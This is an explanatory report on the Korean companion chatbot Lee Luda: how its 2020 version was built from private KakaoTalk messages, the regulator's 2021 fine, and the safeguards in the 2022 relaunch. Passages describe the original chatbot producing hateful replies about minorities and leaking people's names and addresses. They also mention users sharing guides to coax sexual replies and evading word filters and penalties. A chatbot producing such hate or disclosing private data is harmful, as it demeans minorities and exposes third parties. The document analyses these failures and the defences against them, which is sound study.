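# Lee Luda 2.0: Scatter Lab's 2022 relaunch of its chatbot after the privacy scandal

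## Why the first Lee Luda was shut down and fined

Lee Luda (also written Iruda) is a Korean companion chatbot. Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, released the first public version, Lee Luda 1.0, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 and took it down about three weeks later. By then the chatbot had produced hateful replies about minorities, and people had discovered that Scatter Lab had built it from private messages. In April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's data protection regulator, penalised the company under the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA). Scatter Lab officially released a rebuilt version, Lee Luda 2.0, on 27 October 2022.

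### Scatter Lab and its message-analysis apps

Scatter Lab had worked with private messages for years before it made a chatbot. According to *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*, a 2025 case study, the company dates back to 2011 and had raised more than 6.4 billion won (around $5 million) from investors such as NCSOFT and SoftBank Ventures. Two of its apps, Text At and Science of Love, analysed conversations from KakaoTalk, the messenger that over 90% of South Koreans use.

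Science of Love users downloaded a KakaoTalk chat, submitted it to the app and paid around $4.50. The app then reported whether the other person in the chat seemed to have romantic feelings, based on cues like average response time, how often each person texted first, and which phrases and emoticons they used. Only the user who submitted the chat had agreed to anything. Oh points out that the other person had no way of knowing where the conversation had gone.

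The apps left Scatter Lab with a huge amount of casual, intimate Korean, which a chatbot needs to sound like a friend. The company gave its chatbot the persona of a 20-year-old female college student and presented it as everyone's first AI friend. Its product chief said in a broadcast interview that it chose a young woman because most of the development team were women and the main audience was teenage girls and women in their twenties and thirties. Oh finds this explanation weak, noting that the chief executive, the co-founders and most of the engineers were men. *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* reports that the entrepreneur Lee Jae-woong objected to the persona because a woman of that age easily becomes a target of sexual harassment in South Korea. He said developers who had kept this in mind would have picked another age and gender.

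### Three weeks on Facebook Messenger

The chatbot quickly became popular. Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* reports that by early January 2021 it had more than 320,000 users, about 210,000 of them daily, and that 85% were teenagers. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) gives more than 750,000 users after three weeks, and most accounts repeat this figure. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, later gave a figure of 820,000 in an interview with 채 (*Lee Lu-da 2.0*, 2021). He did not explain the difference, but he may have been counting up to the last day of service.

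Within a week of the launch, on 30 December, a post about sexualising the chatbot appeared on Arca.live, a male-dominated forum. Users of such forums then shared "guides" to getting sexual replies from it, with screenshots as proof. Hateful replies followed. When a user asked about lesbians, the chatbot answered "I hate them, they are creepy", one of several examples that Lee collected. It described disabled people as "wrong" and the seats reserved for pregnant women on trains and buses as "disgusting". The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021) also reports a racial slur for Black people and a reply expressing hatred of trans people.

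Before the launch, Scatter Lab had run a pilot with some 2,000 people for about six months, picked out biased and violent keywords from their conversations, and blocked the chatbot from using them. The chief executive later conceded that a list from 2,000 testers was insufficient for 820,000 users. The pilot's small size is probably only part of the explanation, though. "I hate them" contains no slur and is hate speech only because of the question before it, so a longer list of forbidden words would not have caught it. The chief executive made much the same point about labelling training data, which he said was hard because a sentence like "I don't like that person" can be harmless in one conversation and discriminatory in another.

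Accounts disagree about where the hostility came from. Daum's *Foul-mouthed chatbot Luda brings belated lesson in AI ethics* (2021), a Korea Herald article, blames a system that took in users' abusive messages, and likens the case to Tay, the Twitter bot that Microsoft shut down within 16 hours in 2016. Oh distinguishes the two cases because Tay learned from the people who wrote to it, while Lee Luda 1.0 drew on a database that existed before the launch. The PIPC's description of the system fits Oh's version better. If that is right, users could prompt the chatbot to produce a hostile sentence but could not add one to its database. Somebody had typed those words earlier in a private chat, perhaps about something else. It is hard to judge how much abuse the original chats contained because Scatter Lab has not made them public.

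Scatter Lab at first defended the chatbot, saying that it had a keyword filter and would improve with more training. The company issued a statement on 8 January. By 10 January, users of Science of Love were protesting that their KakaoTalk conversations seemed to have leaked, and a hashtag campaign to stop the service was under way. Scatter Lab suspended the chatbot on 11 or 12 January (accounts differ).

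### The two uses of the messages

The PIPC's investigation established how the conversations got into the chatbot. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an English summary of the case, describes two separate ways Scatter Lab used messages from Text At and Science of Love between February 2020 and January 2021.

One was training. Scatter Lab used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users to develop the model, which works out at nearly 16,000 messages per user. During training, a program goes through the messages and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model becomes good at judging which reply suits which remark. (Scatter Lab itself usually spoke of 10 billion messages. The 100 billion in Lee's article stands alone and is probably a slip.)

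Scatter Lab also put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties in a response database and programmed the chatbot to pick its replies from there. Each reply from Lee Luda 1.0 was therefore a sentence that a young woman had sent to somebody she knew. Engineers call this kind of system a retrieval model, which scores the stored sentences against the conversation so far and returns the best match.

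Training on someone's messages without permission is a misuse of them even if no outsider reads them. A response database poses a more immediate danger, because any name or address that the company fails to strip from a stored sentence can appear word for word on a stranger's phone. This seems to be what users noticed in January. Kim (2021), in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*, reported that the chatbot gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers, and Oh mentions addresses that included the apartment building and unit number.

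### The decision of 28 April 2021

The PIPC opened its investigation on 12 January 2021 and spent about a hundred days on it, consulting companies, lawyers, academics and civil society groups. Its chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said that even the experts had disagreed and that the debate had been more intense than ever before. The commission had never before penalised an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information.

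The case centred on consent. The privacy policies of Text At and Science of Love listed "new service development" among the purposes for which Scatter Lab collected data, and the company treated anyone who logged in as having agreed. Park (2021), in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, explains why the commission rejected this. People who logged in to have a chat analysed could hardly have agreed to a new service that might reveal the chat to others. No one could have foreseen a chatbot like Lee Luda from the words "new service development". Using the messages this way also limited people's control over their own information and exposed them to harm they could not predict. The commission concluded that Scatter Lab had no valid consent to this use and had therefore used the messages beyond the purpose for which it had collected them, which PIPA forbids even where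 the original collection was lawful.

The reasoning does not rule out building a chatbot from people's conversations. A company could ask for consent in terms specific enough for users to see what they were agreeing to. It could also try pseudonymisation, which means removing or replacing details so that nobody can identify a person without additional information. The law firm Shin & Kim points out in its note on the decision, *개인정보보호위원회의 ‘이루다’ 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021), that amendments to PIPA had made special provision for using pseudonymised data to develop new services. Park, a partner at the firm, is less comfortable with this route because finding every personal detail in free-flowing chat is very difficult in practice. Scatter Lab could not have relied on it anyway, since the commission found that the company had taken no steps to delete or encrypt the names, mobile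 numbers and addresses in the messages it used for training.

A separate finding was that Scatter Lab had shared AI models and 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, from October 2019, more than a year before the chatbot launched, until January 2021. The sentences contained 22 names without surnames, 34 place names, and people's gender and relationship to each other, such as friend or lover. Park and Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, both say the place names included the district and neighbourhood. The Future of Privacy Forum describes them as lacking those details, which looks like a mistranslation.

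The commission treated the sentences as information that the company had pseudonymised badly. Article 28-2(2) of PIPA forbids anyone who gives pseudonymised information to a third party from including details that could identify a particular person, and posting it on a public GitHub page makes it available to everyone. A first name alone identifies almost no one, but an acquaintance might well recognise someone from their first name, neighbourhood, gender and partner together.

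Scatter Lab also set no age limit for its services and collected the data of about 200,000 children under 14 without the consent of a parent or guardian. Yonhap reports that it collected the data of 48,000 through Text At, 120,000 through Science of Love and 39,000 through Lee Luda. The 39,000 figure is equal to about one in twenty of the chatbot's 750,000 users.

The remaining violations had little to do with the chatbot. In running the two older apps, Scatter Lab had processed information about people's sex lives without the separate consent the law requires. It had kept the data of members who had left, and it had neither destroyed nor separately stored the data of users inactive for more than a year. It had also failed to inform people clearly when asking for their consent. Jo's list matches the commission's total of eight violations if one counts the violation involving children separately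 for the apps and the chatbot.

Scatter Lab had to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900 at the time) for these violations, made up of a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won administrative fine. That is roughly 170 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 people whose messages it had used. A month earlier, Yoon had publicly worried that South Korean penalties were too low by foreign standards, according to Asia Economy's *Personal Information Protection Commission Chair*.

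### The company's defence

Scatter Lab never fully accepted the charge, and its position shifted as the facts came out. On 10 January 2021 it said that it had de-identified all the training data, and apologised only for not having told users specifically about the new use. Three days later it admitted the GitHub disclosure. It said the files were internal test samples containing 100 conversations and about 1,700 sentences, and that the software used to remove real names had missed some. The commission counted 1,431 sentences, and nobody seems to have explained the difference. Cho reported in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy* that the company still saw "no legal issue" with consent and offered to delete data only for users who asked. Users wanted all of it destroyed, and some were already preparing a lawsuit.

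The chief executive gave the company's fullest defence in an August 2021 interview with 채. He said the company had de-identified the information "very strictly" by removing all letters and numbers from the database, so that the chatbot could not leak IDs, passwords, bank accounts, phone numbers or addresses. By "letters" he presumably meant the Latin alphabet, since the chatbot's Korean sentences were still there. He also said that about 20 screenshots had caused the controversy, and that 19 of them were "either manipulated or mosaics".

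Some of this is consistent with the commission's findings. He was talking about the database from which the chatbot took its replies, whereas the commission found that Scatter Lab had neither deleted nor encrypted anything in the training data. A response database without digits would leak far fewer phone and account numbers. But stripping out digits and Latin letters does not remove names or streets written in Korean script, and Park reports that the commission also faulted the company for sharing messages from the response database without pseudonymising them. The January claim about the training data flatly contradicts the commission's finding.

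The claim about the screenshots is harder to assess. It rests on the chief executive's word, and "mosaics" probably means images with parts blurred out, which would leave it unclear what the blurring hid. The claim would not have changed the legal case much, because most of the violations lay in how Scatter Lab had collected, used and kept the data, and the commission could establish those without users' screenshots.

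The commission also ordered corrective measures. Jo and Park both mention them but don't say what they were, and neither reports an order to delete the model or a ban on relaunching the chatbot. On 15 January, more than three months before the decision, Scatter Lab itself had promised to destroy the old database and model. After the decision, the company promised to carry out the corrective measures and said it was working to restrict its services for children under 14. By August it was openly rebuilding the chatbot but had no relaunch date yet.

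## The new training data and the generative model

If Scatter Lab destroyed its old data as promised, it needed new casual Korean conversations, and ordinary written text was a poor substitute. *이루다 Overview*, Yoon's survey of the company's technology, presented at Hanyang University in January 2023, compares a Wikipedia entry about a sixteenth-century admiral with a KakaoTalk exchange about going out for rice cakes. The chat has abbreviations, missing spaces and typed laughter throughout. Scatter Lab's earlier language model had handled small talk best when the company trained it on dialogue alone.

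### The old messages and the new consent

Koo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, reported that Scatter Lab promised in January 2021 to discard the chatbot's database and conversation model once the official investigations were over. But the company would delete the chats people had uploaded to Science of Love and Text At only for users who asked. Koo adds that "this data" would not go into future conversation models. In the English text, "this data" could mean everything from the two apps or only the chats of users who asked for deletion.

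In August 2021 the company went further, telling 채 that it had erased all the databases and conversations it collected in developing Lee Luda. Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* (2023) likewise reports that Scatter Lab discarded all previous training data and trained version 2.0 on new data. Neither account mentions anyone outside the company checking the deletion.

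At least some of the new data again came from Science of Love. The chief executive told 채 that Scatter Lab had updated the app's terms and was asking users for new consent to collect and use their conversations.

A message from before 2021 might have come back this way. A user might have accepted the new terms while an old chat was still on the app's servers. The January promise did not exclude this, though the August statement, taken literally, does. A user might also have uploaded an old chat again. An exported KakaoTalk conversation can go back years, so a file submitted in 2022 could contain messages from 2019 and still count as newly collected data. None of the company's reported statements rules this out.

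A slide in Yoon's survey lists 10 billion KakaoTalk messages and 1 billion messages from Line, a messenger popular in Japan, as Scatter Lab's answer to the general shortage of conversation data. The first figure is a small reason for doubt, because the company used to give the same number for Lee Luda 1.0. But the slide is not evidence that the old messages went into version 2.0. Yoon was covering several years of work, did not say which chatbot used which messages, and did not mention de-identification.

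Renewed consent doesn't close the gap that Oh pointed out in the original collection, because the other person in each chat still has no say. That person's protection depends on how well Scatter Lab pseudonymised the messages. In *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, a report on the October 2022 release, Lee mentions that the company pseudonymised personal information in the training database. The chief executive had told 채 that the process was stricter than the government suggested and that outside experts evaluated it regularly, but he did not name the experts or give their results. Those results would be useful because the PIPC had contradicted the company's previous assurance about its training data.

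Asia Economy also reports that Scatter Lab left specific gender and age information out of the new data to minimise bias. Lee Luda 1.0's replies all came from women in their twenties, whom Scatter Lab could select only because it knew the senders' gender and age. Without that information, it can't make the same selection, and anyone trying to identify a sender has two fewer clues.

The effect on bias is less certain. A message that insults women is just as insulting without a label. Korean also reveals a good deal about the speaker. For example, a woman calls an older brother or older boyfriend *oppa*. The relaunched chatbot still has the persona of a female college student, so it has to learn to talk like one.

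### The beta and the release

Scatter Lab let the public try version 2.0 before officially releasing it. Cha's *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'* reports that an open beta was under way on 26 August 2022. 요즘IT's undated interview with the company's technical chief, Hwang Seong-gu, *황성구 스캐터랩 CTO “관계의 가치를 기술로 구현하고 싶은 분들을 환영합니다”*, seems to come from about the same time, since it mentions a company event in July. At the time of the interview, people could already talk to the chatbot on Nutty, Scatter Lab's own messaging app, and Hwang said that 30% of users played a word-chain game with it.

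He also said the company was building a system for continual learning, in which a model keeps training on real-world data. He did not say whether this data would include people's conversations with Lee Luda. If it did, Nutty would supply training data as well as host the chatbot.

The official release followed on 27 October 2022, a year and nine months after the suspension. Lee lists three additions in this version: a generative model called Luda Gen 1, extra training in relationship-building conversation, and a trial feature for talking about photos.

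### Choosing a reply and writing one

The move to a generative model matters for privacy because it changes where each sentence comes from. Lee Luda 1.0, a retrieval model, chose from about 100 million real messages. If *c* is the conversation so far, *D* the response database and *s(c, r)* the score of a stored reply *r*, its rule was:

reply = the *r* in *D* for which *s(c, r)* is highest

Scoring every sentence in full would take too long, so the system Yoon describes first runs a quick search for stored sentences that are close in meaning. A more thorough model then ranks this shortlist. Scatter Lab trained the ranking model partly on people's judgements of whether a reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation.

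A generative model has no database of replies. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. For a reply made up of tokens *t1* to *tn*, the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

*P(r | c) = P(t1 | c) × P(t2 | c, t1) × … × P(tn | c, t1, …, tn−1)*

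In an invented example, a user writes, "I failed my driving test again." The retrieval system scores the stored sentence "Cheer up, you'll get it next time" at 0.74 and "Jisoo from Mapo failed hers four times lol" at 0.86, so it sends the second. The user is now reading a message that a woman once sent to a friend, including Jisoo's name and neighbourhood. Training the ranking model to prefer specific replies could make this more likely, because names and places make a sentence specific.

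A generative model given the same message would build its reply one token at a time. If it assigned "You'll" a probability of 0.3, then "pass" 0.4, "next" 0.5 and "time" 0.9, the probability of "You'll pass next time" would be their product, 0.054, or about 5%. The model could also generate the sentence about Jisoo, but this would normally be far less likely. Thousands of names could start a reply like that, so "Jisoo" might have a probability of one in 100,000, and each further token would make the whole sentence less likely.

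The company gave up some control in exchange. Yoon notes that staff can filter poor replies out of a response database, whereas a generative model is hard to control and needs further training to make it safe. That advantage of retrieval is easy to overrate at this scale, because reading 100 million sentences at one per second, day and night, would take more than three years.

### Luda Gen 1 and the model before it

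The available technical figures for Luda Gen 1 are second-hand. They come from Yoon, who compares it with a "previous" model that selected its replies:

| | Previous model | Luda Gen 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Selects a reply | Generates a reply |
| Parameters | 130 million | 2.3 billion |
| Underlying design | BERT | GPT-2 |
| Input | Conversation | Conversation, time and profile |
| Context | 15 turns | 30 turns |

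Parameters are a model's internal numbers, and Luda Gen 1 has nearly 18 times as many. Google's BERT is an encoder, which takes in a whole piece of text at once and is therefore suited to judging whether a reply fits. OpenAI's GPT-2 is a decoder, which predicts the next token from the ones before it and can therefore write. Adding the time to the input could help the chatbot avoid saying good morning at midnight. Yoon does not explain what the profile contains, or whether it describes the user or the chatbot.

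The "previous" model, with 130 million parameters, more likely ran during the 2022 beta than in Lee Luda 1.0. Yoon separately describes the retrieval model of 2020, the year the first version came out, as having 400 million parameters and a context of 10 turns. Scatter Lab also experimented with distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. That could explain the "previous" model's smaller size but not its longer context. Luda Gen 1 arrived as an update in the official release, so something else must have been producing the replies before it, and Lee also reports a comparison with a "previous model" that October.

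If so, the beta was still choosing its replies from a list. This may explain an odd passage in the August 2021 interview, more than a year before Luda Gen 1. The chief executive told 채 that the chatbot was learning to say only "completely new sentences". It would take the structure of a sentence from the database and change the content, so that "I'm still doing this" became "I'm working hard". That sounds like rewriting stored messages. The beta's list may have consisted of such rewritten sentences, but this is a guess.

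The longer context is useful but still short for the company's goals. A turn is one person's contribution to a conversation, so 30 turns cover about 15 exchanges, and the model can't use anything earlier unless another part of the system stores it. Yoon describes the aim as a chatbot that talks with over a million people for more than three years, and lists personalised memory among the remaining challenges.

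### Teaching the chatbot to be a friend

A model trained to predict chat messages will produce plausible chat, which can be dull or unkind. Scatter Lab therefore added what it called "Relationship Point Fine-tuning". Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to teach it a particular behaviour. According to Asia Economy, the company defined good conversation and built that definition into the training data, favouring vivid emotion over obvious answers.

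When a user said "I don't even have time to eat", ChatGPT suggested simple meals and planning ahead, while Lee Luda said it wanted to talk to the user's boss. When a user admitted to being bad at singing, Lee Luda replied "So what?" and pointed out that the user sang for fun and was not going to be a singer anyway.

Such replies are funny and sound like a friend's. The chatbot also sides with the user without information about the circumstances, which is harmless when the subject is a busy lunch hour but could be less so when it is a serious quarrel. The reports do not cover how many examples the company used, who wrote them or how it decided which replies built a closer relationship.

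Photo chat, which was still in beta at the official release, recognises pictures that users send and responds to them. This makes the conversation feel more natural, since friends often send each other pictures. It also again raises the problem of the absent third person, because a photo may show people who never agreed to share anything with Scatter Lab. Lee does not report how long the company keeps the photos or whether it trains on them.

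### What the split test measured

From 4 to 23 October 2022, Scatter Lab ran a split test, which usually means giving some users a new version and others the old one over the same period. Lee reports these results compared with the previous model:

- Weekly conversation per user rose by about 40%.
- The share of users with more than 300 conversations on their first day rose by 67%.
- Screen captures per person rose by about 85%.
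- Photos sent per person rose by more than 63%.

All four metrics measure engagement, and they suggest that people found the new version more interesting. A split test is a sensible way to check this because news coverage or a school holiday would affect both groups alike. But the company's published results omit the number of users in each group and the starting values. A 67% rise could be from 3% of users to 5%, or from 30% to 50%. The "300 conversations" are presumably messages or exchanges, since hardly anyone starts 300 separate conversations in a day.

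It is also unclear how much of the increase came from Luda Gen 1. If the new version in the test also included the fine-tuning and photo chat, the results don't show how much each contributed. Photo chat seems the most likely reason for the extra photos.

Scatter Lab measured safety separately by sampling replies, and these measures are not evidence of it. Screen captures are especially hard to interpret for this chatbot because people capture appalling replies, as they did in January 2021, as well as charming ones. Heavy use is also ambiguous in a product for lonely people, because someone who sends hundreds of messages on the first day may be enjoying the conversation or may have nobody else to talk to.

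### Whether private sentences can still come out

Scatter Lab's strongest claim about the new model concerned privacy. Lee said that because the chatbot uses generative AI, the company "fundamentally blocks sentences written by humans from being uttered."

This cannot be literally true, because people have written sentences like "I'm hungry" countless times, and a chatbot designed to talk like a friend would need to say them too. The company probably meant that Lee Luda 2.0 no longer looks up a person's message and sends it on. That is a substantial improvement, because it removes the most direct route by which private messages reached strangers in version 1.0.

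Some risk remains, because generative models can memorise training text. Training raises the probability of each token that actually came next in that text. With most sentences, this teaches the model general patterns. But if a passage appears many times or is very distinctive, the model can end up giving almost all the probability to the original continuation, and then it reproduces the passage word for word.

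In the driving-test example, the sentence about Jisoo was safe mainly because the model was unlikely to begin with her name. But someone who knows Jisoo could supply her name by asking about her. If the model had memorised the sentence, "from Mapo" might then follow with probability close to 1.

In 2020 a team led by Nicholas Carlini of Google extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages of training data from GPT-2, whose design Luda Gen 1 follows. Some contained people's names and phone numbers. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, fewer than Luda Gen 1, and larger models tend to memorise more. Chat logs could pose a particular problem because both members of a couple might upload the same conversation, or one of them might upload it every few weeks to check on the relationship. Unless the company removed the duplicates, the model would be trained on the same messages repeatedly.

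In January 2021, Koo reported, Scatter Lab said that its old conversation model posed "absolutely no risk" of leaking personal information because the AI stored data as vector values, meaning lists of numbers. But GPT-2 also consists of numbers, and it leaked training data. The old model may well have been unable to leak text on its own, but only because it ranked sentences and, unlike Luda Gen 1, could not write them.

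The company might instead have meant a filter that compares each new reply with the training messages and blocks any that match. The filter would have to let common phrases through and focus on longer or more unusual sentences. It would also need to catch near-copies, because changing one word of a sentence about Jisoo can leave her name and neighbourhood intact. Lee does not describe such a filter.

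Pseudonymisation is probably the more important protection. If Scatter Lab replaced "Jisoo" and "Mapo" before training, the model could memorise the whole sentence without revealing either. It could still reveal any name the process missed, or a story distinctive enough for a friend to recognise without names.

The company could test this by giving Luda Gen 1 the first half of messages from its training data and counting how often it completes them word for word. Lee's report of the release announcement includes no such result. The nearest thing to evidence is the chief executive's example of turning "I'm still doing this" into "I'm working hard", a single sentence from before Luda Gen 1 came out.

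## The safeguards against hateful and abusive conversation

Privacy protections alone would not stop a chatbot from insulting minorities or playing along with sexual harassment. In 2020, Scatter Lab relied mainly on a list of banned words to prevent this. For version 2.0, it added a model that detects abusive messages, penalties for users who send them, human review of training data, and a published ethics checklist.

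### Why the banned words were not enough

A word filter blocks any sentence that contains a term on its list. It is fast and predictable, but it can only catch terms already on the list. Scatter Lab had drawn its list from the small pilot before the launch.

Suppose that one user in 5,000 would think of a certain way to provoke a hateful reply and try it. The chance that none of the 2,000 testers tries it is (1 − 1/5,000)^2,000, or about 67%. Among 820,000 users, about 164 would try it, and any of them can show everyone else how by posting a screenshot. The chief executive seems to have reached a similar conclusion, telling 채 that there are "so many ways to tempt AI" into discriminatory remarks.

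A bigger pilot would have produced a longer list of words, but users can also disguise those words. In *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform*, Song, Hong and colleagues studied 6.25 million pairs of messages from SimSimi, another commercial chatbot. They note that many companies' automatic filters are vulnerable to deliberate misspelling.

### What users tried

The best public record of how people treated Lee Luda 1.0 comes from screenshots of conversations that fans posted on a forum about the chatbot. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, collected 639 screenshots. Three researchers labelled each one by what the user talked about and what, if anything, the user was trying to test. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *RICoTA*, dropped 30 on which the labellers disagreed and turned the other 609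 into a dataset for testing language models.

| Purpose of the user | Dialogues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 300 | 49% |
| Technical test | 109 | 18% |
| Test on social issues | 70 | 11% |
| Dating simulation or "taming" | 59 | 10% |
| Hate speech or sexual harassment | 51 | 8% |
| Seeking private information | 20 | 3% |

"Taming" means trying to make the chatbot submissive, usually for sexual satisfaction. The technical tests were mostly innocent, such as checking whether the chatbot remembered an earlier message or could handle typos. About half the users were just chatting.

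These shares do not describe users in general, because people chose which conversations to post. Few would post a dull exchange, so the dataset probably contains too many tests and strange replies. It may also contain too little abuse, since Cho and colleagues took posts only from 1 to 8 January 2021, before trolls flooded the forum.

The individual cases are more useful than the percentages because they show what a safeguard would miss if it only checked users' messages for bad intentions. Some users got sexual replies without typing an explicit word. Others posted screenshots in astonishment after the chatbot raised a controversial subject first. Cho and colleagues also describe users who brought up an everyday topic, such as an address for ordering chicken, and got back what looked like somebody's private information.

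### From a flagged message to a penalty

Lee Luda 2.0 detects abuse with a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories. Asia Economy reports that it checks users' messages for sexual content, aggression and bias. Such a classifier normally learns from labelled examples and gives each message a score for each category. If a score passes a set threshold, the system treats the message as abusive. Because the classifier learns patterns and not just words, it can catch insults that aren't on a list of banned words.

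If the model finds nothing wrong with a message, the chatbot replies as usual. Since the official release, Luda Gen 1 has generated these replies. If the model flags the message, the chatbot either avoids the subject or gives a "kind response" that Scatter Lab prepared in advance. For instance, when a user attacks a minority, it answers, "Isn't that a prejudice?"

The prepared replies are probably the most dependable part of the system, because staff can read every one before a user does. "Isn't that a prejudice?" is a decent answer, since it disagrees with the user without ending the conversation.

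Evasion is harder to defend as a response to sexual harassment. Oh discusses a United Nations report criticising voice assistants with female personas for deflecting abuse or apologising for it, on the grounds that such replies make harassment look acceptable. Apple's Siri, for example, used to answer one sexist insult with "I'd blush if I could". Whether Lee Luda 2.0 has the same problem depends on the wording of its evasions, and Scatter Lab has published few examples.

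The larger gap is that a polite message can still lead to a hateful reply. In the best-known exchange with version 1.0, the user asked about lesbians and the chatbot gave a hateful answer. A model that looks for abuse by users isn't designed to flag a neutral question, so Luda Gen 1 would have to answer it well on its own. A second classifier could check each reply before the user sees it, but neither Asia Economy nor Lee mentions one.

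They also don't give an accuracy figure for the abuse detection model. An experiment by Choi and colleagues gives some idea of how hard the task can be. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4 each of the 609 dialogues with the title of the post, and asked it to pick the user's purpose from the six in the table. GPT-4 agreed with the human label 38% of the time, less than the 49% it would have scored by answering "no test" every time.

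GPT-4 was mostly too suspicious. Judging from the published scores, it recognised only about 77 of the 300 dialogues without a test and about 19 of the 51 that involved hate speech or harassment. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models would probably do better. Scatter Lab's classifier also has an easier job, because it only has to recognise abuse, not guess why somebody is typing it. But the experiment shows that a model can be oversensitive and still miss real abuse.

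Even a low rate of false alarms matters, because most messages are innocent. If 1% of 10,000 messages are abusive, a classifier that catches 95% of abusive messages and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 95 abusive messages and 198 innocent ones. About two thirds of the flagged messages would be innocent. One might come from a woman telling her friend what a colleague had called her, and she would then be asked whether she was prejudiced.

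An odd reply does little harm, but a penalty can cut someone off from a chatbot they think of as a friend. At the same hypothetical error rate, a well-behaved user who sent 300 messages in a day would receive about six false flags. A fair system would therefore have to measure flags relative to the number of messages a user sends, or have a person review cases before imposing a serious penalty.

Lee reports that Scatter Lab introduced the penalty system with the detection model, and planned to strengthen it and monitor "issue keywords" after the release. He does not say what the penalties are or how many flagged messages lead to one. Version 1.0 seems to have had penalties too, because Cho and colleagues found that users invented ways to game the chatbot "without being penalized". Penalties may discourage casual abuse, but they also give determined users a reason to make their abuse less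 obvious.

### Three people judging each sentence

A chatbot that can detect abuse must still be taught to reply decently. In August 2021 the chief executive told 채 that Scatter Lab was writing a guideline on discrimination, drawing on government guidance, research on AI ethics and what he called social and cultural universality. Three people then checked whether the data was discriminatory, by which he presumably meant three people per sentence rather than three for the whole company.

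Using three reviewers reduces careless mistakes. If each is right 90% of the time and they err independently, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. But reviewers with the same gaps in knowledge tend to make the same mistakes. If none of the three has heard a particular insult for disabled people, they will all let it through, and their agreement will make the error look correct. The company has not said who the reviewers were, or whether one objection was enough to remove a sentence.

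Even careful reviewers disagree about this material. The three researchers who labelled the forum screenshots had revised their guideline four times, and Cho and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers scored 0.60 for the user's purpose overall and 0.55 for the category of hate speech and harassment. They were judging the purpose of whole conversations, which is harder than spotting an insult, but their disagreement still supports the chief executive's remark that judging discrimination is "very subjective and ambiguous".

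It is also unclear how much of the data the three-person check covered. No team could read billions of messages three times, so Scatter Lab probably used the check on a smaller set, such as the examples for fine-tuning or for the abuse detection model. If so, the rest of the training data went through automatic filters at most.

### The ethics checklist

Scatter Lab published its own ethical guidelines in early 2022 and replaced them that August with the "AI Chatbot Ethics Checklist". It developed the checklist with the Ministry of Science and ICT, the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), which is a state policy institute, and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards body. Oh says that academics, lawyers and civic organisations also helped write it.

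The checklist follows the ten requirements of South Korea's national AI ethics guidelines: protecting human rights, protecting privacy, respecting diversity, preventing harm, serving the public good, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety and transparency. It is also partly a statement of regret about what went wrong with version 1.0 and partly an advertisement, which opens with messages from users who missed the chatbot and describes Lee Luda as their "precious friend".

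Some of the passages that Oh translates are too vague to check. Scatter Lab promises to "continuously strive for technological improvements" while pursuing the universal ethics of society. In its only sentence on sexual harassment, the company says it has "seriously considered" the issue and keeps thinking about how to be a positive influence. Oh calls this superficial. That seems fair, because an engineer could not use the sentence to decide whether a new version was ready for release.

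Scatter Lab filtered out content that clearly did not suit Luda's persona as a female college student, such as talk about compulsory military service or professional work. This made the persona more consistent but did not make the chatbot safer. Oh sees the filtering as part of the problem because it shapes the data around a narrow idea of how a young woman talks.

The checklist does not bind the company. Cha, in *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum*, describes the June 2022 draft as one that Scatter Lab "intends to comply with independently". When the chief executive presented the final draft on 26 August, a ministry official spoke of supporting a "self-regulatory environment", according to Cha's *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'*. The ministry planned to publish sample checklists that other companies could use for chatbots and other kinds of AI.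 Neither article mentions anyone outside Scatter Lab who would check its compliance, or a penalty for failing to comply.

Lim reported in *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy* that the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association called in January 2021 for the service to stop and to return only after improvements. Scatter Lab suspended the service and made improvements, but the company itself decided when they were sufficient.

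Later chatbot guidance in South Korea also relied on companies' goodwill. In September 2023 the Korea Internet Self-governance Organization (KISO), an industry body, issued what it called South Korea's first chatbot ethics guideline from a private organisation. Scatter Lab sits on KISO's new technology committee alongside Naver, Kakao and the company behind SimSimi. According to KISO (2023), members apply the guideline voluntarily and can base their own policies on it.

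### What a 99.56% safe-response rate means

Scatter Lab's main published evidence on the safety of Lee Luda 2.0 comes from a random sample of the chatbot's replies. Lee reports that the company found 99.56% of them safe, against a target of 99%, which means about one reply in 227 was unsafe.

Lee does not report how many replies were in the sample, and the reliability of the result depends heavily on that number. One unsafe reply out of 225 would round to 99.56% safe, but with so small a sample, the true share of unsafe replies could plausibly be as high as 2.5%, which would miss the target by a wide margin. With 44 unsafe replies out of 10,000, the plausible range would be about 0.3% to 0.6%, and the company could be confident that it had met its target.

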